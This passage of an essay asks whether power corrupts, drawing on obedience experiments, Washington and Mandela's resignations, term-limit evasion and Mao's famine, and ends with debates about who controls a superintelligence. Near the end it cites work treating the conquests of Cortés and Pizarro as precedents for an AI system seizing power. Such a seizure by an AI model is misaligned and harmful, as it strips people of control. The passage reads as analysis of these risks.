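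However, Milgram assured his volunteers that the shocks would do no permanent damage, and some did not believe the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) found in his records that those who did were more likely to stop. His figures therefore probably overstate how many people would knowingly torture a stranger.

For ethical reasons, modern researchers usually stop at 150 volts. Jerry Burger (2009) found that 70% of American volunteers were willing to go past this point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version. In Burger's partial replication, unlike in Milgram's work, seeing someone else refuse made no clear difference (FORRT, *Obedience to Authority*). *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 people in Poland pressed all ten switches, compared with 31 of 40 among those who had first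 taught the learner the material. Chance could explain this difference. These modern studies cannot show how many people would have continued to 450 volts.

Milgram thought that obedient people stop feeling responsible and see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. *Shock Treatment* (2015) instead argues that they were committed to a cause, which for Milgram's volunteers was science. The volunteers' responses to the experimenter's prompts offer some support for this. They often continued after the polite prompts, but refused when he used the last one and told them they had no choice. Kaposi, in *‘Please continue’*, similarly reports from the recordings that volunteers quit as soon as they thought the experimenter was being rude.

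Direct tests of this idea have had mixed results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, gave people an unpleasant online task and told them that it would advance either neuroscience or social science. People went further for neuroscience, which seems more like real science, in two studies but not in a third. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they thought they were helping with a marketing test. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) reports that many of Milgram's obedient volunteers broke the rules of the memory test, which people devoted to the science presumably would have followed. Belief in the cause may explain why they agreed to start, but it explains less well why they kept going while the learner begged them to stop.

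### Character or situation

Psychologists had already begun to doubt that character predicts conduct. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that measures of a personality trait rarely correlate above about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation. One of his sources was a 1920s study by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. The children's honesty on one kind of test correlated on average only 0.23 with their honesty on another.

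The philosopher John Doris concluded in *Lack of Character* (2002) that most people have narrow traits, such as being honest in exams, rather than broad ones, such as honesty or compassion. If so, people's good conduct in familiar settings is a poor guide to how they will behave in new ones, and people who want to behave well should avoid temptation instead of trusting their character.

Seymour Epstein (1979) replied that single acts are a poor measure of anyone. If two acts have a correlation of 0.23, the average of ten acts has a correlation of about 0.75 with the average of another ten:

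(10 × 0.23) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.23) ≈ 0.75.

Character could therefore be real and still predict a particular choice badly. That ten-act average correlates at only about 0.42 with any one further act, and at Józefów one morning's choice mattered more than years of ordinary decency. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) added that situations predict conduct no better. They converted the effects in several famous experiments, including Milgram's, to correlations and got values of about 0.4. Some philosophers also object that Doris refutes a claim nobody made, since Aristotle and his followers never thought true virtue was common.

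### How people behave in disasters

Since the 1950s, sociologists have found that people mostly behave well in disasters, which suggests that unfamiliar danger alone is not enough to weaken their morals. Panic and looting are less common than people expect, and survivors and neighbours do much of the early rescue work. When John Drury and colleagues (2009) studied the London bombings of 2005, survivors described far more help than selfishness, though they may prefer to remember the help. Security camera footage of smaller emergencies is less biased evidence. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and saw at least one bystander step in to calm things down in about nine out of ten.

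There are exceptions. Kelly Frailing and Dee Wood Harper found that the burglary rate in New Orleans more than doubled in the month after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson (2012) studied 18 shipwrecks involving more than 15,000 people. Men survived more often than women, and crew more often than passengers, although women did better when the captain ordered them to go first.

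People can behave better or worse in new circumstances, depending on what is rewarded and what other people are doing. When there are too few lifeboats, one person taking a place may mean that another dies. After a bombing or an earthquake, people can usually help without giving up their own chance of survival, and they see others helping. At Józefów, the men had orders to kill and were under pressure from their comrades to take part.

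### Stable values and changing conduct

Surveys suggest that people's stated values change little. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) examined 183 questions that Americans had answered three times over four years. On most questions, people's answers varied around a settled position and showed little lasting change. Donald Searing and colleagues (2019) asked British members of parliament to rank political values in the early 1970s and again about 40 years later, and found the rankings very stable.

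Upheaval usually has modest effects. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues followed people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland. Their values shifted after the move but later partly returned. Michal Bauer and colleagues (2016) combined studies of people exposed to wartime violence and found that they were slightly more cooperative afterwards, mainly with their own group. The increase was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Ella Daniel and colleagues (2022) found that Australians came to value security more and novelty less during the pandemic. Angelina Sutin and colleagues (2022) measured personality traits rather than values in about 7,000 Americans, and found changes of about a tenth of a standard deviation by 2021 and 2022. A change of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

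None of these researchers surveyed people before and after they took part in a massacre, so values may change more in more extreme conditions. But conduct can also change greatly while stated values stay the same. Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz (2003) found that how much people valued kindness only weakly predicted how kindly they behaved, while valuing tradition or excitement predicted the matching behaviour much better. They suggested that social norms lead most people to be kind whatever their values. If so, people may not realize how much a person's kindness depends on those norms until the norms change.

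Values can also come into conflict for the first time. Suppose a policeman gives a weight of 60 to sparing a stranger and 40 to standing by his comrades. He rarely has to choose between them in Hamburg, but he does at Józefów. If propaganda has halved the weight he gives to sparing Jewish strangers, to 30, he will stand by his comrades. A questionnaire about whether he cared about other people might not detect any change, because it would not distinguish Jewish strangers from anyone else. One of the real policemen told investigators that he had not thought about the killings at the time, and that he began to consider only years later that they had been wrong.

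## Washington, Mandela and others who gave up power

Only a few of the policemen at Józefów stepped out when their commander let them. Some people have given up positions they had much more reason to keep. George Washington did so twice, first as commander of the American army in the War of Independence and then as the first president, and he explained his reasons in his letters.

### The officers at Newburgh

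By late 1782 the fighting in America was nearly over, but Congress could not levy taxes and owed the army a great deal of pay. According to *The Nicola Affair* (Haggard, 2002), the officers, in winter quarters at Newburgh, New York, sent three men to Philadelphia to ask for back pay and the pensions Congress had promised them, but they did not get the pensions. Alexander Hamilton, a member of Congress and Washington's former aide, then advised Washington to keep the army within bounds but also to "guide the torrent" (Haggard, 2002).

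On 10 March 1783 an anonymous address went round the camp. Its writer, an aide to General Horatio Gates, urged the officers to refuse to disband if peace came, or to retreat into unsettled country and ask Washington to lead them if the war went on. Washington called a meeting and turned up unexpectedly. He condemned both ideas and promised to press the officers' case with Congress. He put on spectacles, which they had never seen him wear, and remarked that he had grown grey and almost blind in his country's service. According to Mount Vernon's *Gentlemen, you will permit me to put on my spectacles*, this remark is not in his prepared text. The officers voted their confidence in Congress, which a week later granted them five years' full pay instead of pensions.

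Historians disagree about how close the army came to a coup. Some think politicians who wanted a stronger central government stirred up the trouble and made sure it would fail. Others think Gates's circle only wanted the army to be paid. Either way, Washington could have used the army's threat to support claims he considered just, but he chose not to.

### The legend of the crown

The story that Washington refused a crown goes back to a letter from Colonel Lewis Nicola in May 1782. Haggard read Nicola's letters and found that he had suggested Congress give the veterans land in the west, where those who wished could found a new state with a limited monarchy. Nicola hinted that Washington should head it, but he never directly offered him a crown and had no power to give one. Biographers long described the letter as a proposal, on behalf of a group of officers, that Washington overthrow Congress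 and become king, but Nicola spoke only for himself. He was 65 and commanded a corps of disabled soldiers, which had fewer than 300 men when Congress disbanded it a year later.

Washington wrote back to Nicola the same day, saying that nothing in the war had given him "more painful sensations", and Nicola sent three letters of apology and explanation within a week. A month later General James Varnum wrote to Washington that only absolute monarchy or a military state could save the country. Varnum's view was more extreme than Nicola's, but Washington disagreed with it quite mildly. He may have answered Nicola more harshly because Nicola had imagined Washington himself as king.

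Washington had two aides certify his own copy of his reply to Nicola, an unusual precaution, so he evidently cared what the record would show. But when a historian asked in 1788 to publish the reply without Nicola's name, Washington answered that he had only done his duty and that the letter should stay private. By refusing, he passed up easy credit, although talk of monarchy would also have been awkward during the first presidential election.

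### Two resignations

Washington returned his commission to Congress on 23 December 1783. In January 1777, just after Congress gave him sweeping powers for six months, he had written to its members that the sword should be "the first thing laid aside" once the country's liberties were secure. Museveni also said admirable things about leaving power when he was new to it, but unlike Washington he stayed in office.

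Every elector voted for Washington as president in 1789 and again in 1792. He had wanted to retire after one term and had asked James Madison to draft a farewell, but Hamilton and Thomas Jefferson, who disagreed on most other matters, both urged him to stay. He left office in March 1797.

In his Farewell Address of 1796, Washington wrote of his age and his wish for rest, and in a letter to Hamilton that summer he complained about abuse in the newspapers. He did not say he was leaving after two terms to oppose long rule, though many people remember it that way. In 1788 he had told the Marquis de Lafayette that he saw no sense in term limits, which might deprive the country of the best man in an emergency. Jefferson later made the two-term limit a principle, but it became law only in 1951, after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections.

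### Why he let go

Washington's limited ability to hold on to power explains his resignation in 1783 better than his decision to step down in 1796. By December 1783 he had sent nearly all his soldiers home, and the thirteen states had their own militias, so he could hardly have ruled them by force. In 1796, however, the Constitution allowed him a third term, and he would very probably have won it.

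Washington also had a good life to return to and little to fear from his successors. In February 1784 he wrote to Lafayette that he was enjoying the shade of "my own vine and my own fig-tree". His finances were less comfortable, and in 1789 he had to borrow money to travel to his inauguration.

Reputation probably mattered more. Admirers compared Washington to Cincinnatus, the Roman who, according to legend, saved the city as dictator and then went back to his farm. The painter Benjamin West recalled years later that George III had said Washington would be the greatest man in the world if he went home. When a friend urged Washington to run for president again in 1799, he objected that people would accuse him of "concealed ambition". A leader who cares this much about seeming disinterested gains from resigning only if the people whose respect he wants admire restraint, and many rulers surround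 themselves with people who beg them to stay.

These motives, like his principles, all gave Washington reason to resign, so his resignations do not show how much he would have sacrificed for those principles. His 1777 letter is better evidence that he held them, because he wrote it when he had just gained power and the war was going badly.

### The people he did not release

Washington's comfortable retirement depended on the power he kept over enslaved people. In 1799 there were 317 enslaved people at Mount Vernon, his estate in Virginia, and he owned 123 of them outright. As president he lived in Philadelphia, where Pennsylvania law let enslaved people claim their freedom if a non-resident owner kept them there for six months. In 1791 he told his secretary to send the enslaved people in his household out of the state before the six months were up, on a pretext that would deceive both them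 and the public.

In May 1796, four months before George Washington published his Farewell Address, a young enslaved woman named Ona Judge escaped from his house and reached New Hampshire. Washington asked a federal customs official to get her back. She offered to return if the Washingtons promised to free her when they died, but he called such a bargain "totally inadmissible". She legally belonged to the estate of his wife's first husband, so he could not have freed her without paying the estate. Ten years earlier, he had written that he sincerely wished to see slavery abolished. In his will, he directed that the people he owned be freed, but only after his wife's death.

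Washington therefore showed restraint towards Congress and the voters, but not towards the people over whom he had most control, who could not vote him out or damage his name among the people he respected. This fits Doris's view that people have narrow traits, though Washington, like the Spanish settlers, may simply never have applied his principles to everyone.

### Mandela's single term

Nelson Mandela's values had a harder test, and long before he had power he had shown what he was willing to give up for them. At his trial in 1964, facing a possible death sentence, he told the court that he had fought against both white and black domination and was prepared to die for a democratic society. He spent 27 years in prison. In 1985 he refused an offer of release because the government wanted him to renounce armed struggle while his party, the African National Congress, remained illegal.

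Nelson Mandela became president of South Africa in 1994, said early on that he would serve only one term, and left in June 1999. The constitution allowed him a second term, and his party won about 66% of the vote in the 1999 election without him as its leader. He also publicly accepted the new Constitutional Court's 1995 ruling that struck down two of his proclamations on local elections.

Mandela was 80 when he left office, and his deputy, Thabo Mbeki, was already doing much of the daily work of government. But old age does not make rulers leave. Grothe and Vaughan (2026), in *Overstaying Their Welcome*, note that Paul Biya of Cameroon is still in office at 93. Like Washington, Mandela won enormous admiration by stepping down.

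Mandela and Washington disprove the claim that power *always* corrupts. Lord Acton made that claim only about absolute power, which neither man had over the citizens he governed. Mandela answered to courts, a free press and a party with other strong leaders. We also cannot tell from two famous men how most people would behave in their place.

### Sulla and Diocletian

Some very harsh rulers have also resigned. The Roman general Lucius Cornelius Sulla marched on Rome, won a civil war and became dictator in 82 BC. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. According to the historian Appian, who wrote more than two centuries later, the first lists included about 40 senators and 1,600 wealthy businessmen. Sulla rewrote the constitution to strengthen the Senate, and by 79 BC he had given up his office and retired to the country.

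Sulla could safely give up power because he had settled tens of thousands of loyal veterans on confiscated land across Italy, and most of those who might have taken revenge were dead. Modern dictators also try to make retirement safe. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) argue that outgoing rulers often shape the next constitution so that their successors cannot easily punish them. According to Tanaka's *Retirement Planning for Dictators*, autocrats who hold competitive elections receive assurances that they can leave office in peace.

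The Roman emperor Diocletian began the empire's harshest persecution of Christians in 303 and abdicated two years later after a serious illness. His co-emperor, Maximian, reluctantly abdicated on the same day, but tried twice to regain power and died after the second attempt. Diocletian stayed in his palace on the Adriatic. When former colleagues asked him to come back, he is supposed to have replied that they would not ask if they could see the cabbages he was growing.

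The two emperors had held the same rank and left it together, so their position cannot explain why only one tried to return. The difference must lie in the men themselves, perhaps in their health or their appetite for power. But Diocletian's willingness to give up power did not make him kind to his subjects. A ruler can be willing to leave and still have terrible aims, especially if he thinks he has achieved them.

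### The American nuclear monopoly

Countries have sometimes held back as well. From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them for conquest or to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

Some prominent people thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly to stop rivals from getting the bomb. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. Both reasoned that the American advantage would not last, and that an early war would be less terrible than a later one in which both sides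 had the bomb.

The argument depends on how likely the later war is. Suppose that attacking now would kill 10 million people, while a war between two nuclear powers would kill 100 million. If the chance of the later war is 30%, waiting leads to 30 million deaths on average, and attacking looks better. If the chance is 5%, waiting leads to 5 million, and attacking looks worse. Nobody in 1946 could estimate this chance with any confidence. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought such a war, but they came close enough in 1962 that luck may be part of the reason.

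American leaders had practical reasons to reject a preventive war. They had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers estimated that an attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The public was also tired of war. Soldiers and their families demanded that the troops come home quickly, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. Intelligence analysts thought a Soviet bomb was most likely to come in 1953, so the matter did not seem urgent.

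Moral objections mattered too. President Harry Truman had approved the use of atomic bombs on Japan, but the day after Nagasaki he ordered that no more be dropped without his permission. According to a cabinet member's diary, he said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1950, after a member of his government publicly called for a war to compel peace, Truman said preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

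By then the monopoly was over, so this statement is weak evidence of why he had held back earlier. The small stockpile may be enough to explain his restraint. The United States never had the chance of an easy victory, so we can't tell from its restraint what it would have done with one.

### How often leaders leave

Presidents reach their term limits often enough for researchers to count how many leave. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, found 234 cases of presidents reaching the limit in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018. In 174 of them, nobody made a serious attempt to get around it. There were 60 attempts, and 40 succeeded, so the limit failed about 17% of the time. Versteeg and colleagues write that about a third of presidents tried to stay, but 60 out of 234 is 26%. Outside the strongest democracies, they put the share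 who tried at about half.

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. They used other methods:

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor they hoped to control | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution that restarted the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |

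Popular resistance caused most of the failures when presidents tried to stay in office. Courts were more likely to help a president stay than to stop him, and only Colombia's constitutional court blocked an attempt.

Leaving on time is therefore common, but not everyone who left did so on principle. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay and had not tried because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues rightly do not count this as an attempt. If half of the 174 quiet departures were like his, then a president wanted to stay on 147 of the 234 occasions, or 63%. The true figure cannot be known. Even some leaders who weaken democracy leave when their terms end. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) covers 27 cases since 1999 in which elected leaders eroded democracy. Twenty of those leaders had left office, six of them because of term limits. One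 of the six was Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico, who found it easier to leave because an ally he had chosen would succeed him.

Grothe and Vaughan found at least 36 countries whose current leader had changed the rules on term limits or benefited from such a change. But a count of current leaders makes overstaying look more common than it is, because leaders who stay longer are more likely to be in office when the count is made. If one leader in ten stays for 40 years and the others leave after eight, the long-stayers make up about 36% of those in power at any time.

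Resignations by rulers who are not legally required to leave are much rarer and harder to count. In NewsDay's *How African presidents leave power*, the political analyst Zamchiya gives a preliminary tally of 333 departures from executive office in Africa since 1954. He counts 20 (6%) as voluntary resignations, compared with 112 coups and 29 natural deaths in office. The tally includes democratic and temporary leaders, so the 6% is not a rate for autocrats.

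A list in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Dictator Demise Study* (2019) focuses on authoritarian rulers, but it uses "voluntary retirement" loosely. The category includes Deng Xiaoping, who remained the most powerful man in China after he gave up his main posts, and Reynaldo Bignone of Argentina, who called elections under pressure from protesters. Many autocrats never retire. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor counted 79 who died in office between 1946 and 2012.

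Autocrats who are willing to share power also tend to lose it early. In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2014) found that reformers in authoritarian states usually either introduced democracy or fell from power fairly quickly, so the rulers who lasted were rarely reformers. For example, university graduates liberalized more than other autocrats, and they made up 58% of rulers in their first year but 36% of those in their thirtieth. This turnover only partly explains why long-serving autocrats reformed less, because even the reformers did most of their reforming in their first year. Treisman suggests that rivals may have pushed them harder at the start, or that their thinking changed once they felt secure.

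## What the cases share, and whether competence outlasted values

Some people in these cases did far more harm once they had power, while others hardly changed or gave the power up. The table compares the eight kinds of case. Its last column uses the five explanations for why powerful people behave badly: value change, revelation of existing values, selection of ruthless people, pressure of the position, and bad information.

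| Case | What people gained | How suddenly | Strength of the evidence | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory leaders | Control over other students' pay | Within minutes | Strong on cause, but the power was slight | Revelation, perhaps some value change |
| Lottery winners | Money, but little power over others | In a day | Strong | None needed, since conduct hardly changed |
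| Elected politicians | Control of contracts and budgets | On election night | Fairly strong | Revelation, through opportunity and weaker sanctions |
| Museveni | An army and a state | In days, then growing for decades | Good record, no comparison group | Revelation or value change, plus pressure |
| The Bolsheviks | A state | Overnight | Good record, no comparison group | Revelation for Lenin, pressure for many others |
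| Conquerors | Nearly complete power over strangers | Within months or a few years | Good on conduct, poor on earlier values | Revelation of values that excluded strangers |
| Battalion 101 | Power to kill, under orders | In a morning | Fairly good, but from the killers' own testimony | Pressure, followed by value change |
| Washington and Mandela | An army, a presidency | Over months or years | Good records of two unusual men | None needed for their resignations |

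The idea that power reveals values people already held fits more of these cases than any other explanation. This is partly because there is little evidence that could contradict it, since hardly anyone recorded what the settlers or the mayors valued before they gained power.

The best evidence of value change comes from people who had already started to behave badly. The policemen who volunteered for firing squads had first shot people under orders. Trotsky defended terror in theory after he had used it, and the players in Rustichini and Villeval's games revised their ideas of fairness after playing for money. In all three cases, people's values seem to have changed to fit what they had already done. Power may therefore change people mainly by leading them to do things they later have to justify to themselves. This kind of change is not inevitable, since Las Casas came to condemn what he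 had been doing.

### Fear, chance and ambition

Frightened rulers and secure ones harmed different people. Lenin and Museveni faced armed enemies and turned mainly on rivals, critics and anyone they suspected of helping those enemies. The Spanish settlers on Hispaniola had little to fear from the Taíno, and the invaders of the Chatham Islands had received an offer of peace. Both groups still killed or enslaved people whose labour or land they wanted, because safety removes fear as a motive for cruelty but not greed or contempt.

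Lottery winners had no rivals either, and they did no detectable harm. Unlike the settlers, they had nobody at their mercy. The leaders in the Swiss experiment had power over their followers, though only over small sums, and many took extra money from them without being under any threat themselves. Washington and Mandela had political opponents but could leave office without expecting prison or death, so whether a ruler can safely lose may matter more than whether he has rivals.

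People who gained money or power by chance did limited harm, even in the Swiss experiment and the close Indian elections. The rulers who did the most harm had fought or conspired for their positions. Selection could explain this contrast, but so could the amount of power, because none of the people who gained power by chance were given armies.

Of these cases, the policemen at Józefów came closest to receiving terrible power without seeking it. Most of them became killers, so the selection of people who seek power cannot be the whole explanation.

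### What the thesis requires

A human case supports Soares's thesis only if the person's competence carried over to the new situation and his decent values did not. A ruler who becomes both cruel and incompetent is not an example, however much harm he does.

Yudkowsky's MIRI essay assumes that reality keeps correcting wrong beliefs, but power can shield people from that correction. When a ruler overestimates the harvest, the peasants go hungry instead of him, so he discovers his mistake only if somebody dares to tell him.

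### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave this problem its best-known name in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998). He argued that a ruler can make people praise him but cannot find out whether they mean it. The more they fear him, the less they will criticize him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to fear them. Wintrobe's example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him all their prizes for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

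The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu made a more dangerous mistake. In December 1989 he addressed a crowd in Bucharest, apparently expecting support, but people jeered, and he was dead within four days. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses his case to introduce a mathematical model of the problem. In the model, a crowd always cheers a popular ruler, and cheers an unpopular one more often the more repressive he is.

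Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 40% chance that he is popular. If repression is mild, a crowd might cheer an unpopular ruler only 10% of the time. After hearing cheers, he can put the chance that he is popular at

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 87%.

If repression is so harsh that a crowd would cheer an unpopular ruler 90% of the time, the figure is

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 43%.

The cheering has told him almost nothing.

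However, Gehlbach and colleagues disagree with Wintrobe that this must make the ruler less secure. His opponents can't tell whether the cheers are sincere either. A very repressive ruler also has his police ready, so he can easily send them out whether or not he needs to. A ruler is in most danger at moderate levels of repression, where he may be unpopular but do nothing, gambling that the cheers are real. Fear is therefore more likely to leave a ruler misinformed than to weaken his hold on power.

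*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression protects a dictator for now but makes losing power later worse for him. Such a dictator therefore cares more about loyalty than competence when he appoints subordinates, and becomes more likely to make a disastrous decision.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 China's leader, Mao Zedong, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize the country rapidly. The state merged farms into huge communes and moved tens of millions of peasants into steelmaking and other work. Mao had forced cautious colleagues to confess to "rightist conservatism" and promoted those who agreed with him, so local officials competed to report implausibly good results.

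Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) report in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* that in June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare, almost twice the average on British farms today. By late September, officials in Qinghai were claiming 64 tonnes. All 22 provinces for which the paper gives figures exaggerated that year's grain harvest, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

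According to EBSCO's *Great Leap Forward famine*, officials inflated harvest figures at every step from the village to the capital. Even modest lies compound quickly. If officials at four successive levels each add 17%, a harvest of 200 million tonnes is reported as 375 million (200 × 1.17⁴ ≈ 375).

Mao's government made an error of about this size. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture told Mao that the harvest was about 425 million tonnes, and at least 375 million, after trying to correct for local officials' exaggeration. The true figure was about 200 million.

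Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with all this grain, and he proposed planting less. In 1959 the area sown with grain fell by about 9% and output fell by 15%, yet China's net grain exports rose to 4.2 million tonnes, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s. In March of that year, Mao told officials that peasants would not rebel if the state took no more than a third of their grain. Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a review of a collection of archival documents, reports that the state then took 39.7% of the crop, before selling some of it back to the villages. The false figures could make this look moderate:

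| | |
|---|---|
| Actual harvest in 1959 | 200 × 0.85 = 170 million tonnes |
| Amount the state took | 170 × 0.397 ≈ 67 million tonnes |
| Share of an imagined harvest of 375 million | 67 ÷ 375 ≈ 18% |

In August 1959 the government lowered its official figure for the 1958 harvest to 250 million tonnes. By that figure, the state's share would still have been 27%, well within Mao's limit.

Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that villages kept, on average, almost three times the food they needed to prevent mass starvation. But the government set each region's quota in advance from past harvests, so it took too much from productive regions where the crop had fallen furthest. Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43% of the deaths to this inflexible system. Fan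 and colleagues note that the government had reduced quotas for flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956. They conclude that it failed to do so in 1959 because it did not know how bad the harvest was.

### Whether Mao knew

Provincial officials seem to have known about the famine long before Beijing acted. From 1959 they returned more grain to villages in the worst-hit provinces, but the central government did not systematically direct grain to those provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues infer that the central government was largely unaware of the famine. Leaders who knew about it and did not care would also have sent no relief, but they would have had little reason to plant less grain, so the cut in planting is better evidence that Mao believed the reports, at least at first.

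*Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) argues that Mao's later ignorance was wilful. In late 1958 Mao had condemned the overwork and starvation and recognized that officials' fear of being called rightists was a major cause. But when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in July 1959, Mao purged him and began a new, even harsher drive against rightists. Officials became still more afraid to report bad news, and some stopped others from reporting it. In Guizhou, for example, a county party secretary ordered the police to withhold 100 letters of complaint.

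In October 1960 Mao received a report that about a million people had died in a single prefecture. He ordered investigations. He also asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which he could have done a year earlier.

Mao's case therefore combines bad information with bad values. He didn't know how much grain there was, but he had punished the people who might have told him, even though he had already recognized what such punishment did. Honest advice from a person or a machine would have helped only if he had been willing to listen. The case fits the thesis poorly because his judgement failed along with his concern for the peasants.

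The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev fell for a smaller deception, the "Ryazan miracle". In January 1959 an envoy from Moscow persuaded Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of the Ryazan region, to double his promised meat deliveries to 150,000 tonnes, three times the annual plan. In December Larionov announced that he had succeeded. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) gives the true figure as 60,000 tonnes. Larionov killed himself in September 1960, just before he was due to lose his post.

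Larionov's men had threatened local officials to get the meat, but Gorlizki doubts that fear alone explains the fraud. The party chief of Kirov, a similar region, also bullied his subordinates, yet they lied much less. Gorlizki thinks they had weaker personal ties and so would not take such risks for one another. If he is right, loyalty among officials can lead them to lie to a ruler even when they fear him less.

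### Where competence lasted

Mao remained much better at defeating rivals than at feeding people. He lost influence after the famine, but in 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, partly to remove his deputy Liu Shaoqi, and stayed in power until he died in 1976. A ruler may lose his position within days of misjudging a rival but can keep it for years after misjudging a harvest. This difference in feedback could explain why skill at keeping power often outlasts skill at governing.

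Several cases fit the thesis if competence means only the ability to win and keep power. Museveni has outmanoeuvred his opponents for forty years while abandoning most of the democratic restraint he promised. His government has also had some economic success, which makes him a better fit than Mao. The Bolsheviks won a civil war and ruled for seven decades, but their early economic policies failed so badly that they had to bring back private trade. Washington and Mandela are counterexamples because both led ably and kept their restraint towards the citizens they governed.

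Conquest looks like an even better fit. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each began with a few hundred Spaniards and within a few years overthrew empires of millions in lands they had never seen. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, treats such conquests as suggestive evidence about how an AI system might seize power, though he stresses that he is not a historian. Both men knew how to exploit local divisions and take a ruler hostage, and these methods worked in both Mexico and Peru. Neither their religion nor the king's instructions restrained them much.

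But the famous conquerors are the ones who won. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 400 men, and only four of the roughly 300 who marched inland survived. Cortés and Pizarro also benefited from smallpox and from Indigenous allies, who far outnumbered the Spaniards. Skill in conquest also did not always make someone good at ruling. Pizarro's former allies murdered him in his own palace, and the settlers on Hispaniola destroyed the workforce that had made them rich.

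It is also unclear how decent the conquerors were to begin with, since many had probably never felt obliged to treat strangers well. Conquest is therefore better evidence that skill can carry over to an unfamiliar world than it is that decent values cannot.

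## Whether secure, absolute power would make people better or worse

Every ruler described so far had limited power. Cortés needed Indigenous allies, Ceauşescu needed an army that would fire on crowds, and Mao's successors dropped much of his programme after he died. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than people at almost everything. A person who commanded an obedient one might need no help from anyone else and might live indefinitely. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* points out that democracy depends on a balance in which no single bad actor can do too much damage. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition.

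*Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* draws a pessimistic conclusion from selectorate theory, which concerns how many supporters a ruler needs. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 to spend on staying in power. If he depends on ten generals, he can give each 100. If he depends on 10,000 voters, he can give each only 0.1, so he does better to build roads and hospitals that they can all use. The fewer people he needs, the less reason he has to govern well, and a ruler with a superintelligence needs no one. But the theory describes only the pressure that other people put on a ruler, and without that pressure his conduct depends on what he wants.

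### Herd's case for secure power

In 2026 two writers on the forum LessWrong debated what such a person would do. One was Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, and the other writes as cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revised them some ten times, and still disagreed when they published. Both would prefer that nobody build an obedient superintelligence, but they disagree about whether it would be worse for one or a few people to control such AI or for many people to have it.

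Herd gives the full argument in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It has four premises:

1. Most people wish others more good than harm.
2. Circumstances shape people's conduct, and over time their character, more than is commonly believed.
3. Rulers have always held power in bad circumstances. Rivals could kill them and their families, courtiers lied to them, and treating subjects well cost them money.
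4. An obedient superintelligence would remove all three problems.

Herd concludes that competition for power corrupts people but that secure power "probably purifies" them. On this view, a basically decent ruler would hear criticism, ask the AI whether it was fair, and become kinder and more consistent over decades or centuries.

Herd's main historical example is Russian serfdom. Herd says that the nobles mostly mistreated their serfs for money, sometimes most harshly when they faced ruin themselves, and that sadism was rare. Herd admits to knowing about the period only from asking two AI models.

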